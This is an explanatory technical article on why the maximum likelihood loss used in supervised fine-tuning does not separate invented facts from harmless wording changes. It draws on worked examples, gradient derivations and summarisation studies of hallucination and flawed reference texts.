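# Maximum likelihood fine-tuning on human demonstrations and its failure to separate important errors from unimportant ones

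## Fine-tuning on human demonstrations and the complaint against it

A language model is a program that computes how probable a piece of text is and writes by producing probable text. Developers first train the model on a very large and varied body of writing, then adapt it to particular tasks, such as summarising articles or answering questions. A common way to adapt it is to collect examples of people doing the task and train the model further until it gives those examples a high probability. This is called maximum likelihood fine-tuning, after the statistical term for such a goal. In 2020 a group at OpenAI complained that this goal does not distinguish between a made-up fact and an unexpected synonym. The group proposed also training on human judgements of quality, and many developers now add a stage of this kind.

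### Tokens, pretraining and demonstrations

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers fix the list of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, in advance. Meta's Muse Glimmer, a model for consumer hardware, has a vocabulary of 202,048 tokens (*Muse Glimmer 30B*, 2026), and Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 has about 262,000 (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write, the software picks one token using those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

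Models acquire this ability in pretraining, by learning to predict the next token of existing documents. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pretrained the models for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the work that led to the complaint, on 200 to 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly. But it may follow a question with either an answer or more questions, depending on which is more likely given its training text.

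Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows this down by training the model on prompts, each paired with a demonstration, which is a text, usually written by a person, that the model should learn to reproduce for that prompt. Stiennon and colleagues took theirs from Reddit, where people who write long posts often add a one- or two-sentence summary labelled "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). In one example, a man of twenty asks for advice the day before his first ever date. He and the girl are going to cycle to the beach, he is "a bit scared", and he does not know whether to bring anything. His summary starts "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified" and ends by asking what to bring and what to do. The post is the prompt and the summary is the demonstration, or reference text. After filtering, the dataset held 123,169 such pairs.

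Training on this pair goes token by token. At one point, the model receives the post and the summary up to "going to the", and computes a probability for every possible next token. The man wrote "beach", so training adjusts the model's parameters to make "beach" more probable in that position. The same happens at every other position, and success is measured by the probability the model gives to the man's exact words.

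During fine-tuning, the model predicts each word from the human's preceding text, not from its own output. Even if it had put most of its probability on "mountains" where the human wrote "beach", it would next predict the word after "going to the beach". In use, a model that has produced "mountains" has to continue from "mountains", and it may well go on to ask about hiking boots. The usual name for this mismatch is exposure bias, which Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, count among the intrinsic limitations of standard SFT.

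### What counts as an invented fact

Much of the vocabulary for invented facts comes from research on summarisation, where a summary can be checked against its source document. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, say that a summary contains a hallucination if the document does not support some part of it. Paraphrases and statements that a reader could infer from the document do not count as hallucinations.

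They divide hallucinations by where the material comes from. Their main example is a BBC article on Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative member of parliament who had just won his party's nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions the office of mayor and names Khan as the likely Labour rival, but it doesn't confirm that he had ever been mayor. This is an intrinsic hallucination because the summary misuses material from the source. Another system wrote about "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The name Nigel isn't in the article, so this is an extrinsic hallucination, which adds material from outside the source.

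Information that a summary adds to its source can still be true. A third system mentioned the "2016" mayoral election. The article does not give the year, but the year is right, and the journalist who summarised the article for the BBC also included it. A statement is faithful if the given source supports it and factual if it is true of the world, so "2016" is factual but not faithful. Similarly, the Reddit summary's author may really have been terrified, but the post supports only "a bit scared" and "really nervous". When a person asks a model a question without supplying a document, there is no source to be faithful to, so only factuality applies.

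Maynez and colleagues report no consensus on whether a summariser may add true background knowledge, though they would allow it. They had three annotators judge each summary of 500 articles. Most hallucinations were extrinsic, meaning they added information that wasn't in the article. Over 90% of these were wrong, so allowing true additions would have made little difference for the systems they studied. Those systems were small by present standards, and a model with better knowledge of the world would presumably guess details such as years correctly more often.

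### Major errors, minor errors and synonyms

Invented facts also differ in how much harm they do, which neither of these distinctions measures. In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) needed a rule that hired annotators could apply quickly, so they based one on how newspapers handle errors. An error is major if knowledgeable readers would probably recognise it and a newspaper that printed it would have to run a correction or retraction to keep its reputation. An error is minor if most readers would miss it or consider it unimportant, so that the newspaper could leave it uncorrected.

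Their instructions count it as a major error if a summary puts a fire in Seattle when the article puts it in Portland, has the wrong party winning an election, or says the fire happened at 2am when the article gives no time. Minor errors include misspelling a name and calling a woman one of Prince Harry's six "godmothers" instead of godparents. Several minor errors in one sentence count as a major one.

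The test depends on readers and editors, so it will not settle every case. It does show that the seriousness of an error has little to do with how much text it changes. Writing "Seattle" for "Portland" changes one word, as does writing "godmothers" for "godparents".

Major errors were also more common than minor ones, at least where summaries had to be very short. Wan and colleagues collected ratings for 200 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, written by a fine-tuned model with 406 million parameters. With beam search, a standard method that extends several candidate texts in parallel and returns the most probable, 44.5% of the summaries had a major error and 12% had only a minor one. With the same method on a second news dataset, from CNN and the Daily Mail, no summaries had a major error and 2% had a minor one. Summaries in that dataset can follow the article's wording much more closely,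 so there are fewer chances to make a mistake.

Some differences in wording are not errors at all. In the London example, one system reported that Goldsmith had been chosen to "stand in" the mayoral election and another that he had been chosen to "contest" it, which means the same thing. The first system also called Goldsmith a "former" mayoral candidate, which the article does not confirm. Anyone comparing the two sentences would ignore the verb and question "former". If the reference text used "contest", however, both "stand in" and "former" would be departures from it.

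### The complaint of 2020

Stiennon and colleagues write in the introduction to their paper that fine-tuning on demonstrations had brought marked improvements. But a gap remained, they write, between the objective, making human-written text likely, and what developers wanted, which was output that people would judge to be good. The first of several causes they give is that the maximum likelihood objective has "no distinction between important errors", such as making up facts, and unimportant ones, such as picking the exact word from a set of synonyms.

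The claim is compatible with the objective discouraging invented facts, since the objective does penalize a model for predicting "Seattle" where the reference has "Portland". The complaint is that it penalizes the model in the same way for predicting "coast" where the reference has "beach", and that nothing in the objective marks the first error as worse. Maynez and colleagues, whom the OpenAI group cites at this point, had already observed that training on the likelihood of reference summaries does not necessarily reward a model for being faithful, and that an unfaithful summary could still have a reasonable likelihood under the model.

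Two other causes stand beside it in the same sentence of the OpenAI paper:

- Low-quality demonstrations. The objective pushes the model to give probability to every demonstration in the dataset, the careless ones included.
- The shift between training and sampling. A model that has only ever continued human text may do worse when it continues its own.

All three problems can lead a model to invent a fact, and it is hard to tell from the output alone which one did. If a summariser adds a year that the article lacks, the loss may have penalised wrong years too lightly, the reference summaries may have often included years from outside the article, or an odd word earlier in the summary may have caused the error. In a plain-language account of the same work, OpenAI added that a model that has learned to predict what a person would say may also make up facts when it is unsure.

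The complaint helped motivate the paper's method, but the paper does not test the complaint in isolation. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries from models trained further on human comparisons to summaries from models with SFT alone. That further training added thousands of hours of new human judgement, scored whole summaries rather than single tokens, and had the model learn from its own output. Any or all of these changes could explain the gain.

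The researchers acknowledged that a fair comparison with SFT would have required spending a similar amount of labour on writing excellent demonstrations for fine-tuning, which they judged too expensive. If the resulting model had caught up, poor demonstrations would have seemed to be the main cause. Even that experiment would have left the first cause largely untested. A direct test would keep the demonstrations fixed and change only how heavily the loss counts a wrong fact.

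The paper also does not define "important" beyond its two examples, though its instructions to annotators come closer to a definition. On a seven-point scale for accuracy, annotators could give a summary with any unsupported statement at most 5, and were to give 4 to one with a "substantial" unsupported statement. They therefore had a rule for telling large errors from small ones, which the objective used to train the supervised models lacked.

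Stiennon and colleagues called invented facts in Reddit summaries fairly low-risk and easy to spot. But they worried about more capable systems doing more important work, because they expected those systems' mistakes to be subtler and to matter more for safety.

### Where demonstrations stand in 2026

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is still the first step in turning a base model into a product. It is the first stage of NVIDIA's pipeline in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own output, usually follows SFT. A stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers often comes between the two. The open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 went through all three stages, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive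 Preference Optimization* (2026).

The pattern has exceptions. The Laguna coding models went from SFT straight to reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, and the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) lists no stage based on human preferences. DeepSeek-R1's training alternated SFT with reinforcement learning and used the model's own best outputs as the second round of demonstrations. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this loop as common at the frontier.

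The demonstrations have changed more than the objective. Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned on fewer than six million tokens of summaries, all written by Reddit users. The Laguna team made three passes over roughly 40 billion tokens. Much of the material now comes from other models. Meta mixed synthetic and human-generated data for Muse Glimmer, and Jiang and colleagues see a continuing shift towards data from open-weight models. "Human demonstration" is therefore a looser term than it was in 2020, though the standard loss is computed the same way whoever wrote the reference text.

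This first stage probably still matters more in some finished models than in others. Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only the SFT stage to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models on a range of safety tests. The results were remarkably similar, which the team had not expected and does not want to generalize to other model families. The Gemma 4 developers added post-training examples that encourage attribution to the source, hedging and refusal, and scores on factuality tests improved without losses elsewhere. Because this changed what the model imitates, it leaves open how much of the remaining trouble comes from the way the loss counts errors.

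## How the likelihood loss prices an error

To find the probability of a whole answer, multiply the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens: the first token given the prompt, the second given the prompt and the first token, and so on. The product is tiny for any answer of normal length, so developers take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. They then flip the sign, so that a better prediction gives a lower number. For a prompt x and a reference text with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

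loss = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The loss is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A reference token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.61. The terms are summed with equal weight, and fine-tuning lowers the average of this sum over all the demonstrations. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) adds an adjustable weight to each term in the same formula, and standard SFT sets every weight to 1.

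### Two models with the same loss

Suppose an article reports a fire that killed three people, and the reference summary is "The blaze killed three people". For simplicity, let each word be one token. Two models assign the same probabilities to "The", "killed" and "people" but different probabilities to "blaze" and "three".

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "blaze" | 0.25 | 0.90 |
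| Main alternative to "blaze" | "fire", 0.70 | none above 0.10 |
| Probability of "three" | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Main alternative to "three" | none above 0.10 | "seven", 0.70 |
| Loss on "blaze" | 1.386 | 0.105 |
| Loss on "three" | 0.105 | 1.386 |
| Loss on both | 1.49 | 1.49 |

Models A and B have equal losses, but their summaries are not equally good. For their final human evaluations, Stiennon and colleagues generated summaries by always taking the most probable token. Under that rule, Model A writes "The fire killed three people" and Model B writes "The blaze killed seven people". A newspaper would have to correct only Model B's sentence. If the software instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, Model B still gets the death toll wrong about three times in four.

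The worse model can have the lower loss. If Model A gave "blaze" a probability of 0.20 instead of 0.25, its loss would rise to 1.71 nats, and a developer who chose the model with the lower loss would pick the one with the false death toll.

This happens because the calculation uses only the probabilities of "blaze" and "three". The loss would be the same if the 0.70 that Model B puts on "seven" were on "several" or "zebra". Statisticians call a score with this property local. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) compares the log score with other strictly proper scores, whose expected value is best only when the stated probabilities are the true ones. The log score is the only local one among them when there are more than two possible outcomes, a result that *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) credits to Bernardo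 in 1979. The other scores need the whole distribution, and no computer can list the probability of every possible text, because with Muse Glimmer's vocabulary there are more than 10²⁵⁰ texts of 48 tokens.

Shao and colleagues get around this by applying the other scores one token at a time. The Brier score, for example, is twice the probability of the reference token minus the sum of the squared probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary. Model B would get a better Brier score for spreading its 0.70 over a hundred different numbers than for putting it all on "seven". But the Brier score would not separate Model A from Model B either if their small leftover probabilities are alike, since 0.70 squared is the same whether the word is "fire" or "seven". Locality is therefore only part of the problem, because a loss can depend on the whole distribution without depending on what the words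 mean.

Some people who evaluate forecasts also defend locality. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends that evaluations always include the log score, partly because non-local scores can favour a forecast for reasons other than the probability it gave to what happened. This is a good argument for weather, where only one outcome occurs, but it is weaker for summaries, because an article can have many correct summaries and the reference is just one of them.

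### What the gradient corrects

Training changes the model by following the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's numbers. The simplest place to see this is the model's last step. For each token v in the vocabulary the model computes a raw score z(v), called a logit. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

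p(v) = exp z(v) / Σ exp z(u), with the sum over all tokens u

If r is the reference token, the loss at this position is −z(r) + log Σ exp z(u). Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

- p(r) − 1 for the reference token
- p(v) for every other token v

Gradient descent raises the reference token's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers each other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability.

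For Model A at "blaze", the gradient is −0.75 on "blaze" and +0.70 on "fire". For Model B at "three", it is −0.75 on "three" and +0.70 on "seven". The corrections are numerically identical, although one discourages a synonym and the other a false death toll.

SFT gives every token a weight of one, but the size of the correction depends on how improbable the model considered the token. Model B's "three", at a probability of 0.25, gets a correction seven and a half times as large as Model A's "three", at 0.90. An improbable token gets a large correction whether or not it matters. Papers that propose changes to SFT often say that it treats all tokens equally, which is true of the weights but not of the corrections. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives the gradient above and concludes that "all tokens are weighted equally", and *Probability-Entropy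 Calibration* (2026) says that standard SFT treats every token as equally informative.

In *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) trace both the strength and the fragility of SFT to the larger corrections it makes on less probable tokens. A reference token may be improbable because the model is uncertain and the token carries useful new information, or because the model confidently prefers a good alternative, in which case the token may be noise. The gradient on the reference token is the same in both cases. One demonstration can mix essential reasoning with interchangeable words, formatting habits and the occasional mistake, and the largest corrections go to whichever of these the model gave the lowest probability.

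The emphasis on improbable tokens is sometimes useful. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) compares the usual loss with −p, the negative of the token's probability. For a reference token with probability 0.01, the correction under −p is a hundred times smaller than under the usual loss. The usual loss fitted the training data better where the base model's prior knowledge was weak, and −p fitted it better where that knowledge was strong.

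Maximum likelihood penalizes tokens that are not in the reference according to their probability, regardless of their meaning. It can therefore penalize a synonym of the reference token more than an unrelated word. If Model A gives "fire" a probability of 0.70 and "picnic" 0.01, training pushes "fire" down seventy times as hard as "picnic". Ren, Wu and Zhu (2023) write in *EMO* that maximum likelihood treats all such tokens as "equally incorrect", even synonyms, which is true only in the sense that the penalty ignores meaning.

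These corrections apply to the logits at one position. The model uses the same parameters at every position, so the actual update combines corrections from many tokens, which may reinforce or cancel each other.

### Likelihood as distance from the demonstrators

The loss treats synonyms less harshly over a whole dataset than a single reference suggests. If many people summarise the same article and a share q(v) of them write v at this position, the average gradient on the logit of v is p(v) − q(v). Training therefore lowers the logit of "fire" only while the model uses the word more often than people do, and the gradient is zero when the two probabilities match.

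The same holds for whole texts. If q(y) is the probability that a demonstrator writes y and p(y) is the model's probability for it, the average loss is

−Σ q(y) log p(y) = −Σ q(y) log q(y) + Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

Splitting the last logarithm into log q(y) − log p(y) confirms this, because the terms with log q(y) cancel. The first sum on the right is the entropy of the demonstrators' distribution, which measures how much they vary. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from their distribution to the model's, which is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training can't change the demonstrators' distribution or its entropy, so minimising the average loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence. *Beyond MLE* (2023) sets out this equivalence, and *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) states it for language models in general.

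The order of the two distributions matters because each term of the divergence is multiplied by q(y). The loss is therefore large when the model gives almost no probability to something demonstrators write. A text that no demonstrator would write has q(y) = 0 and contributes no term. An invented death toll, for example, raises the loss only by taking probability away from texts that people do write.

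Suppose that in the example 30% of demonstrators write "blaze", 70% write "fire", and all of them write "three". A model that matches these frequencies exactly still has a loss of 0.61 nats on the two words, averaged over demonstrators, all of it from the choice between "blaze" and "fire". Model A's average loss is 0.16 nats above that minimum. Model B's is at least 2.42 nats above it, even if all of its remaining 0.10 probability for the first word is on "fire". The models tied earlier because the loss was computed on one reference. With enough demonstrators, the objective favours the model that gets the death toll right.

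But the rate of exchange between errors has not changed. Take two further models:

- Model C matches the demonstrators' wording exactly and gives "three" a probability of 0.70.
- Model D always writes "three" but uses "blaze" 71% of the time instead of 30%.

Models C and D each have a loss about 0.36 nats higher than a perfect model's. Model C's summaries give a wrong death toll three times in ten, while readers of Model D's summaries would probably never notice anything wrong. The loss fails to separate an important error from an unimportant one here, which is the OpenAI group's complaint, and no number of extra demonstrators would fix it.

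Averaging weakens a related argument, that imitation penalises harmless rewording. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, calls this the diversity argument. There are many valid ways to convey a message, but supervised training penalises even slight departures from the demonstrator's text. It may also require phrasing that is hard for the model to learn when the model could already produce an equally good answer. Goldberg finds the argument intuitive but is "still not convinced" that this is a central problem, because supervised learning works very well in practice and reinforcement learning is difficult.

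The KL derivation supports that doubt. A model that loses probability on "fire" in one example regains it in examples where other people wrote "fire". This correction is less direct in real datasets, where each Reddit post has only one summary and the model has to learn from other posts that the two words are interchangeable. But Goldberg's doubt does not settle the complaint about invented facts, because a loss could leave synonyms unpenalized and still penalize a wrong number too little. Goldberg's main argument for reinforcement learning is about what happens when demonstrations answer questions that the model cannot.

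### The exact-match reply

The derivation also leads to the best reply to the complaint. The KL divergence is zero only when the model's distribution matches the demonstrators'. Such a model would write "seven" for "three", or add unsupported details, exactly as often as the demonstrators do. The loss would not need to treat some errors as worse than others, because the model would add no errors of its own.

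Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, accept that in principle a model that matched the distribution of error-free training text would make no errors, but it would need a prohibitive amount of data. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, note more generally that most training objectives lead to the same result if the model can represent the true distribution and the data are unlimited. The choice of objective matters when either condition fails.

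Both conditions fail for language models. On the data side, Kalai and colleagues turn a model into a test of whether statements are valid: accept a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and reject it otherwise. They then prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate of this test) − V/E − δ

V and E are the numbers of plausible valid statements and plausible erroneous ones. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so V/E is small. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the threshold. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their true share. Training on the log loss tends to make δ small too, because if δ were large, the model could lower its loss by scaling those probabilities up or down, and training would not yet have reached a minimum.

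When both terms are small, a model that cannot separate true statements from false ones must generate some false ones. This is clearest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none in the right season.

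Limited capacity has a similar effect. A model that uses only the last two words as context cannot determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the earlier pronoun is outside that context. If both are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Modern models use far more context, but their capacity is still finite.

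These results are about base models, but the reasoning should largely carry over to SFT, which uses the same loss on far less text. The bound counts every false statement equally, so it indicates how much error to expect but not how serious that error will be. The objective also determines where the remaining error goes. If a model has room to improve either its choice between "blaze" and "fire" or its death toll, training favours whichever improvement reduces the total loss across the dataset more. Choices of wording arise in almost every sentence and death tolls only occasionally, so it seems plausible that a good deal of fine-tuning goes into matching style, though this argument does not show how much.

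In a toy example, Theis and colleagues fitted a single bell-shaped distribution to data that no such distribution could match. Minimising the KL divergence gave a wide distribution that covered all the data but also a lot of empty space. Minimising either of two other distance measures gave a narrower distribution that fitted one part of the data well and missed the rest. For a language model, the empty space would be text that no demonstrator would write, including summaries with the wrong death toll.

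Theis and colleagues also show that a model with a good loss can produce mostly bad output. Their example is a mixture that samples from an excellent model 1% of the time and from a terrible one the other 99%. The mixture gives any text at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model gives it, so its total loss on the text is at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, higher. They had images in mind, where good models can differ by thousands of nats. On a 48-token summary, 4.61 nats is about 0.10 per token, which a developer would probably notice, but on a 1,000-token answer it is less than 0.005 per token. Nobody would build such a model deliberately, but the example shows that a low loss does not guarantee reliable output.

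Changing the loss can improve a real model too. Shao and colleagues report substantial improvements from replacing the log score with the Brier or spherical score without changing other settings, including in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. These gains are evidence that the choice of loss matters for imperfect models. However, the tests measured general quality in translation, summarisation and answers to open-ended questions, so the results don't show whether the loss affects how often a model invents facts.

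### An explicit cost for each kind of error

The obvious alternative is to specify what each error costs. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, trained translation systems this way. In the notation of *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023), the risk for one source text is

risk = Σ P(ŷ | x) Δ(ŷ, y)

The sum runs over possible outputs ŷ, and Δ is the penalty for producing ŷ when the reference is y. Because there are too many outputs to list, training uses a limited number of candidates. If "fire" for "blaze" has a penalty of 0 and a wrong number has a penalty of 1, Model A has a risk of at most 0.10 and Model B a risk of about 0.75. The two models no longer tie, and the probability on "seven" now enters the calculation directly.

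Shen and colleagues could use any evaluation metric to set the penalties, and they found significant improvements over maximum likelihood, but a metric may be as poor as the loss at separating important errors from unimportant ones. BLEU, a standard translation metric, counts word sequences shared with the reference. "The fire killed three people" and "The blaze killed seven people" each share four single words, two pairs and one run of three with the reference "The blaze killed three people", so BLEU gives them the same score.

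*Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (2016) made much the same criticism four years before the OpenAI group did, objecting that maximum likelihood penalises alternative outputs "whether near or far from the ground truth target". It adds a sampling step to the likelihood objective so that training takes account of the different rewards of alternative outputs. This method, too, needs someone to define the rewards.

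Ren and colleagues penalize each token by its probability multiplied by its distance from the reference token, which they measure by comparing a pretrained model's vectors for the two words. Words that can replace each other, such as "glad" and "happy", should be close, and "cat" and "galaxy" far apart. This should help with "blaze" and "fire". But similarity of use is a poor guide to whether a word makes the sentence false, even though it is a reasonable guide to whether the word fits. The method may do little for numbers, since "three" and "seven" also appear in very similar contexts and would probably count as close. The same could be true of two cities or two months.

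Kalai and colleagues propose a simpler scoring rule for tests of language models. A correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. A model that assigns a 70% probability to seven people having died would lose 2 points on average by giving that answer, so it should abstain. They considered setting penalties by real-world harm but judged it impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Their rule therefore distinguishes wrong answers from "I don't know" but gives all wrong answers to a question the same penalty.

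### Log probability and human judgement

If the loss misses much of what people care about, a summary's log probability should poorly predict whether they like it. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by taking pairs of summaries of the same post, written by the same model, and checking how often a human labeler preferred the summary with the higher log probability. They computed the log probabilities with their supervised models, which had 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Random guessing would agree with the labeler half the time.

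| Model that wrote both summaries | Log probability, 1.3B | Log probability, 6.7B | Reward model, 6.7B | Another labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1.3B | 58.7% | 61.9% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| Supervised, 6.7B | 54.5% | 54.3% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| Trained on human feedback, 6.7B | 48.0% | 47.3% | 62.3% | 60.4% |

On summaries from the model trained on human feedback, log probability matched human preferences at most 50% of the time, no better than chance. Computing it with the larger supervised model added about three percentage points on summaries from the smaller supervised model and nothing on the others. The reward model, trained to predict human preferences, stayed well above chance throughout.

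Some of this disagreement probably has causes other than the importance of the errors. Log probability is a sum of negative terms, so each extra token lowers it, and it favoured the shorter summary in roughly 70 to 74% of pairs, while labelers slightly favoured the longer one. The pairs from the feedback-trained model were also hard to judge, as labelers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time. Labelers were also choosing the better summary overall, based on coverage and clarity as well as accuracy. The result is good evidence that likelihood is a poor measure of quality among decent summaries, but it does not show how much of the disagreement came from invented facts.

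Other researchers have found that the relationship depends on how probable the text is. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) reports that people generally rate more probable sentences higher up to a point, after which ratings fall, and that the most probable sentences were surprisingly bad. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) cites several studies with the same pattern, and one that places the turning point near the entropy of human-written text, where a sentence is about as surprising as an ordinary human one.

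The loss looks like a better measure of quality when it is used to compare different models. These comparisons usually use perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) compares versions of a chatbot with different sizes and architectures, and finds that perplexity on test data accounts for about 93% of the variation in how sensible people judged their replies. This is compatible with the OpenAI result, because a model that predicts text much better than another has probably learned more about nearly everything, including facts, whereas two samples from one model differ in ways that likelihood may not capture.

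The link between perplexity and task performance seems to be weaker for factual knowledge. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) ranks many variants of one architecture by pretraining perplexity and by their performance on three tasks after fine-tuning. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.87 for a set of language-understanding tests and 0.80 for one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, but 0.69 for WebQuestions, a set of factual questions.

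Perplexity on held-out text can get worse during fine-tuning while the model's answers get better. *LIMA* (2023) tracked perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples during training. It rose, which would normally suggest overfitting, but ChatGPT's ratings of the model's answers also rose. *LIMA* therefore chose which version of the model to keep by hand, using 50 validation examples, rather than using perplexity to decide when to stop training.

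## Reference texts that contain unsupported or poor content

In the death-toll example, the reference was correct. If a reference contains a mistake, or a detail that its source does not support, likelihood training teaches the model to reproduce that too. Training cannot ignore such a reference as an outlier, because the loss grows without limit as the probability the model gives the reference approaches zero.

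### The cost of ignoring a bad demonstration

The loss on a reference token is 13.8 nats when the model gives it a probability of one in a million, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A single reference that the model gave zero probability would make the average loss infinite, however well the model predicted everything else.

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, trace many invented facts to this property. They use Gigaword, a large collection of news articles and their headlines. One article opens with the news that Microsoft is unveiling its first new operating system for personal computers in five years. The headline adds that the upgrade is available to businesses "Thursday", a day that does not appear in the text. A model can make "Thursday" probable here only by also making days of the week probable after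 other articles that do not mention one.

Suppose 2% of headlines add "Thursday" without support and the rest correctly leave it out. A model that adds the word 2% of the time has an average loss of 0.10 nats on this choice, compared with 0.28 for a model that gives the word a probability of one in a million. Likelihood training therefore favours the model that adds the unsupported word more often.

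Bad references also complicate the OpenAI group's complaint that the loss treats facts and synonyms alike. Giving facts more weight, the obvious response, would push the model harder towards inventing dates when a reference contains an unsupported one, such as "Thursday".

Other references are supported but not very good. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate the Reddit summaries for overall quality, and only 23% of the human-written ones got the top score. Their larger supervised model, trained to imitate these summaries, got the top score 20% of the time. For news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary.

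### Unsupported details in BBC summaries

Maynez and colleagues measured how often reference summaries contain unsupported material and how often the output of models trained on them does. They used XSum, which pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Each summary is the journalist's introductory sentence, so it often contains a name or detail that the rest of the article does not repeat.

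They compared the human summaries of 500 articles with summaries by four systems trained on XSum. One system was a recurrent network that could copy words from the article, and another was a convolutional network that also used the article's topics. The other two were transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. One started from random parameters and the other from BERT, a model pretrained on a large body of text.

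Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in every summary and labelled each as intrinsic (taken from the article but misused) or extrinsic (new). A summary counted only if all three annotators agreed on the label for at least one word. In a second round, annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google to check whether the unfaithful model summaries were nevertheless true.

| Writer of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Faithful or true |
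|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with copying | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 27.3% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 26.9% |
| Transformer, random start | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 25.3% |
| Transformer, BERT start | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 34.7% |
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | not checked |

By this count, the models imitated the references quite well, since their summaries contained unsupported material about as often as the journalists' did. The journalists added new material more often than any of the models.

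Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true and left them out of the second round, but over 90% of the models' extrinsic additions were wrong. A journalist who wrote "2016" knew when the election was. The models had learned to include such details because BBC summaries tend to have them, but they mostly lacked the information to get them right.

A comparison of the two transformers supports this reading. They had the same design and fine-tuning data, but only one was pretrained. The pretrained model made true extrinsic additions in 6.6% of its summaries, compared with 3.4% for the other. Pretraining apparently supplied some of the missing knowledge, though not much by present standards.

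Intrinsic errors are harder to attribute to the references. The models misused the article's material more than twice as often as journalists did, so many of these errors seem to come from the models' poor processing of the article. Journalists also make unsupported inferences from their own articles. For example, one might write "President Obama" when the article mentions Obama and the presidency without connecting them. The study cannot show exactly how much the references contributed to either kind of error, because all four systems learned from the same ones.

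Models can also produce unsupported content more often than their references do. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, studied dialogues in which one speaker is given a snippet of text to draw on. In a dataset based on Wikipedia, two linguists found unsupported content in 62.0% of the human replies. After fine-tuning on this dataset, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produced it in 81.2% of its replies. The definition is strict and includes opinions and personal experiences, which made up about half of the unsupported human content. But a model that only matched the rate in its references would not show this increase. Dziri and colleagues suggested several causes, including exposure bias and the sampling method, but did not test them.

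One of their models produced fewer unsupported replies (36.0%) than its references contained. Its training used special tokens to steer it towards objective replies that the snippet supported. However, the linguists judged 42.0% of its replies uncooperative, mostly because it copied large parts of the snippet without regard to the conversation.

### Scoring summaries against flawed references

Flawed references affect evaluation as well as training. The standard measure for summaries, ROUGE, counts how many words, word pairs or longer sequences a summary shares with the reference. If the reference contains a year that the source text doesn't support, a summary scores higher with that year than without it.

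ROUGE can also give a high score to a summary that is plainly false. The recurrent network's sentence described "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" as already elected mayor of London, yet it scored 45.7 for single-word overlap, compared with the system's average of 30.0 over the 500 articles.

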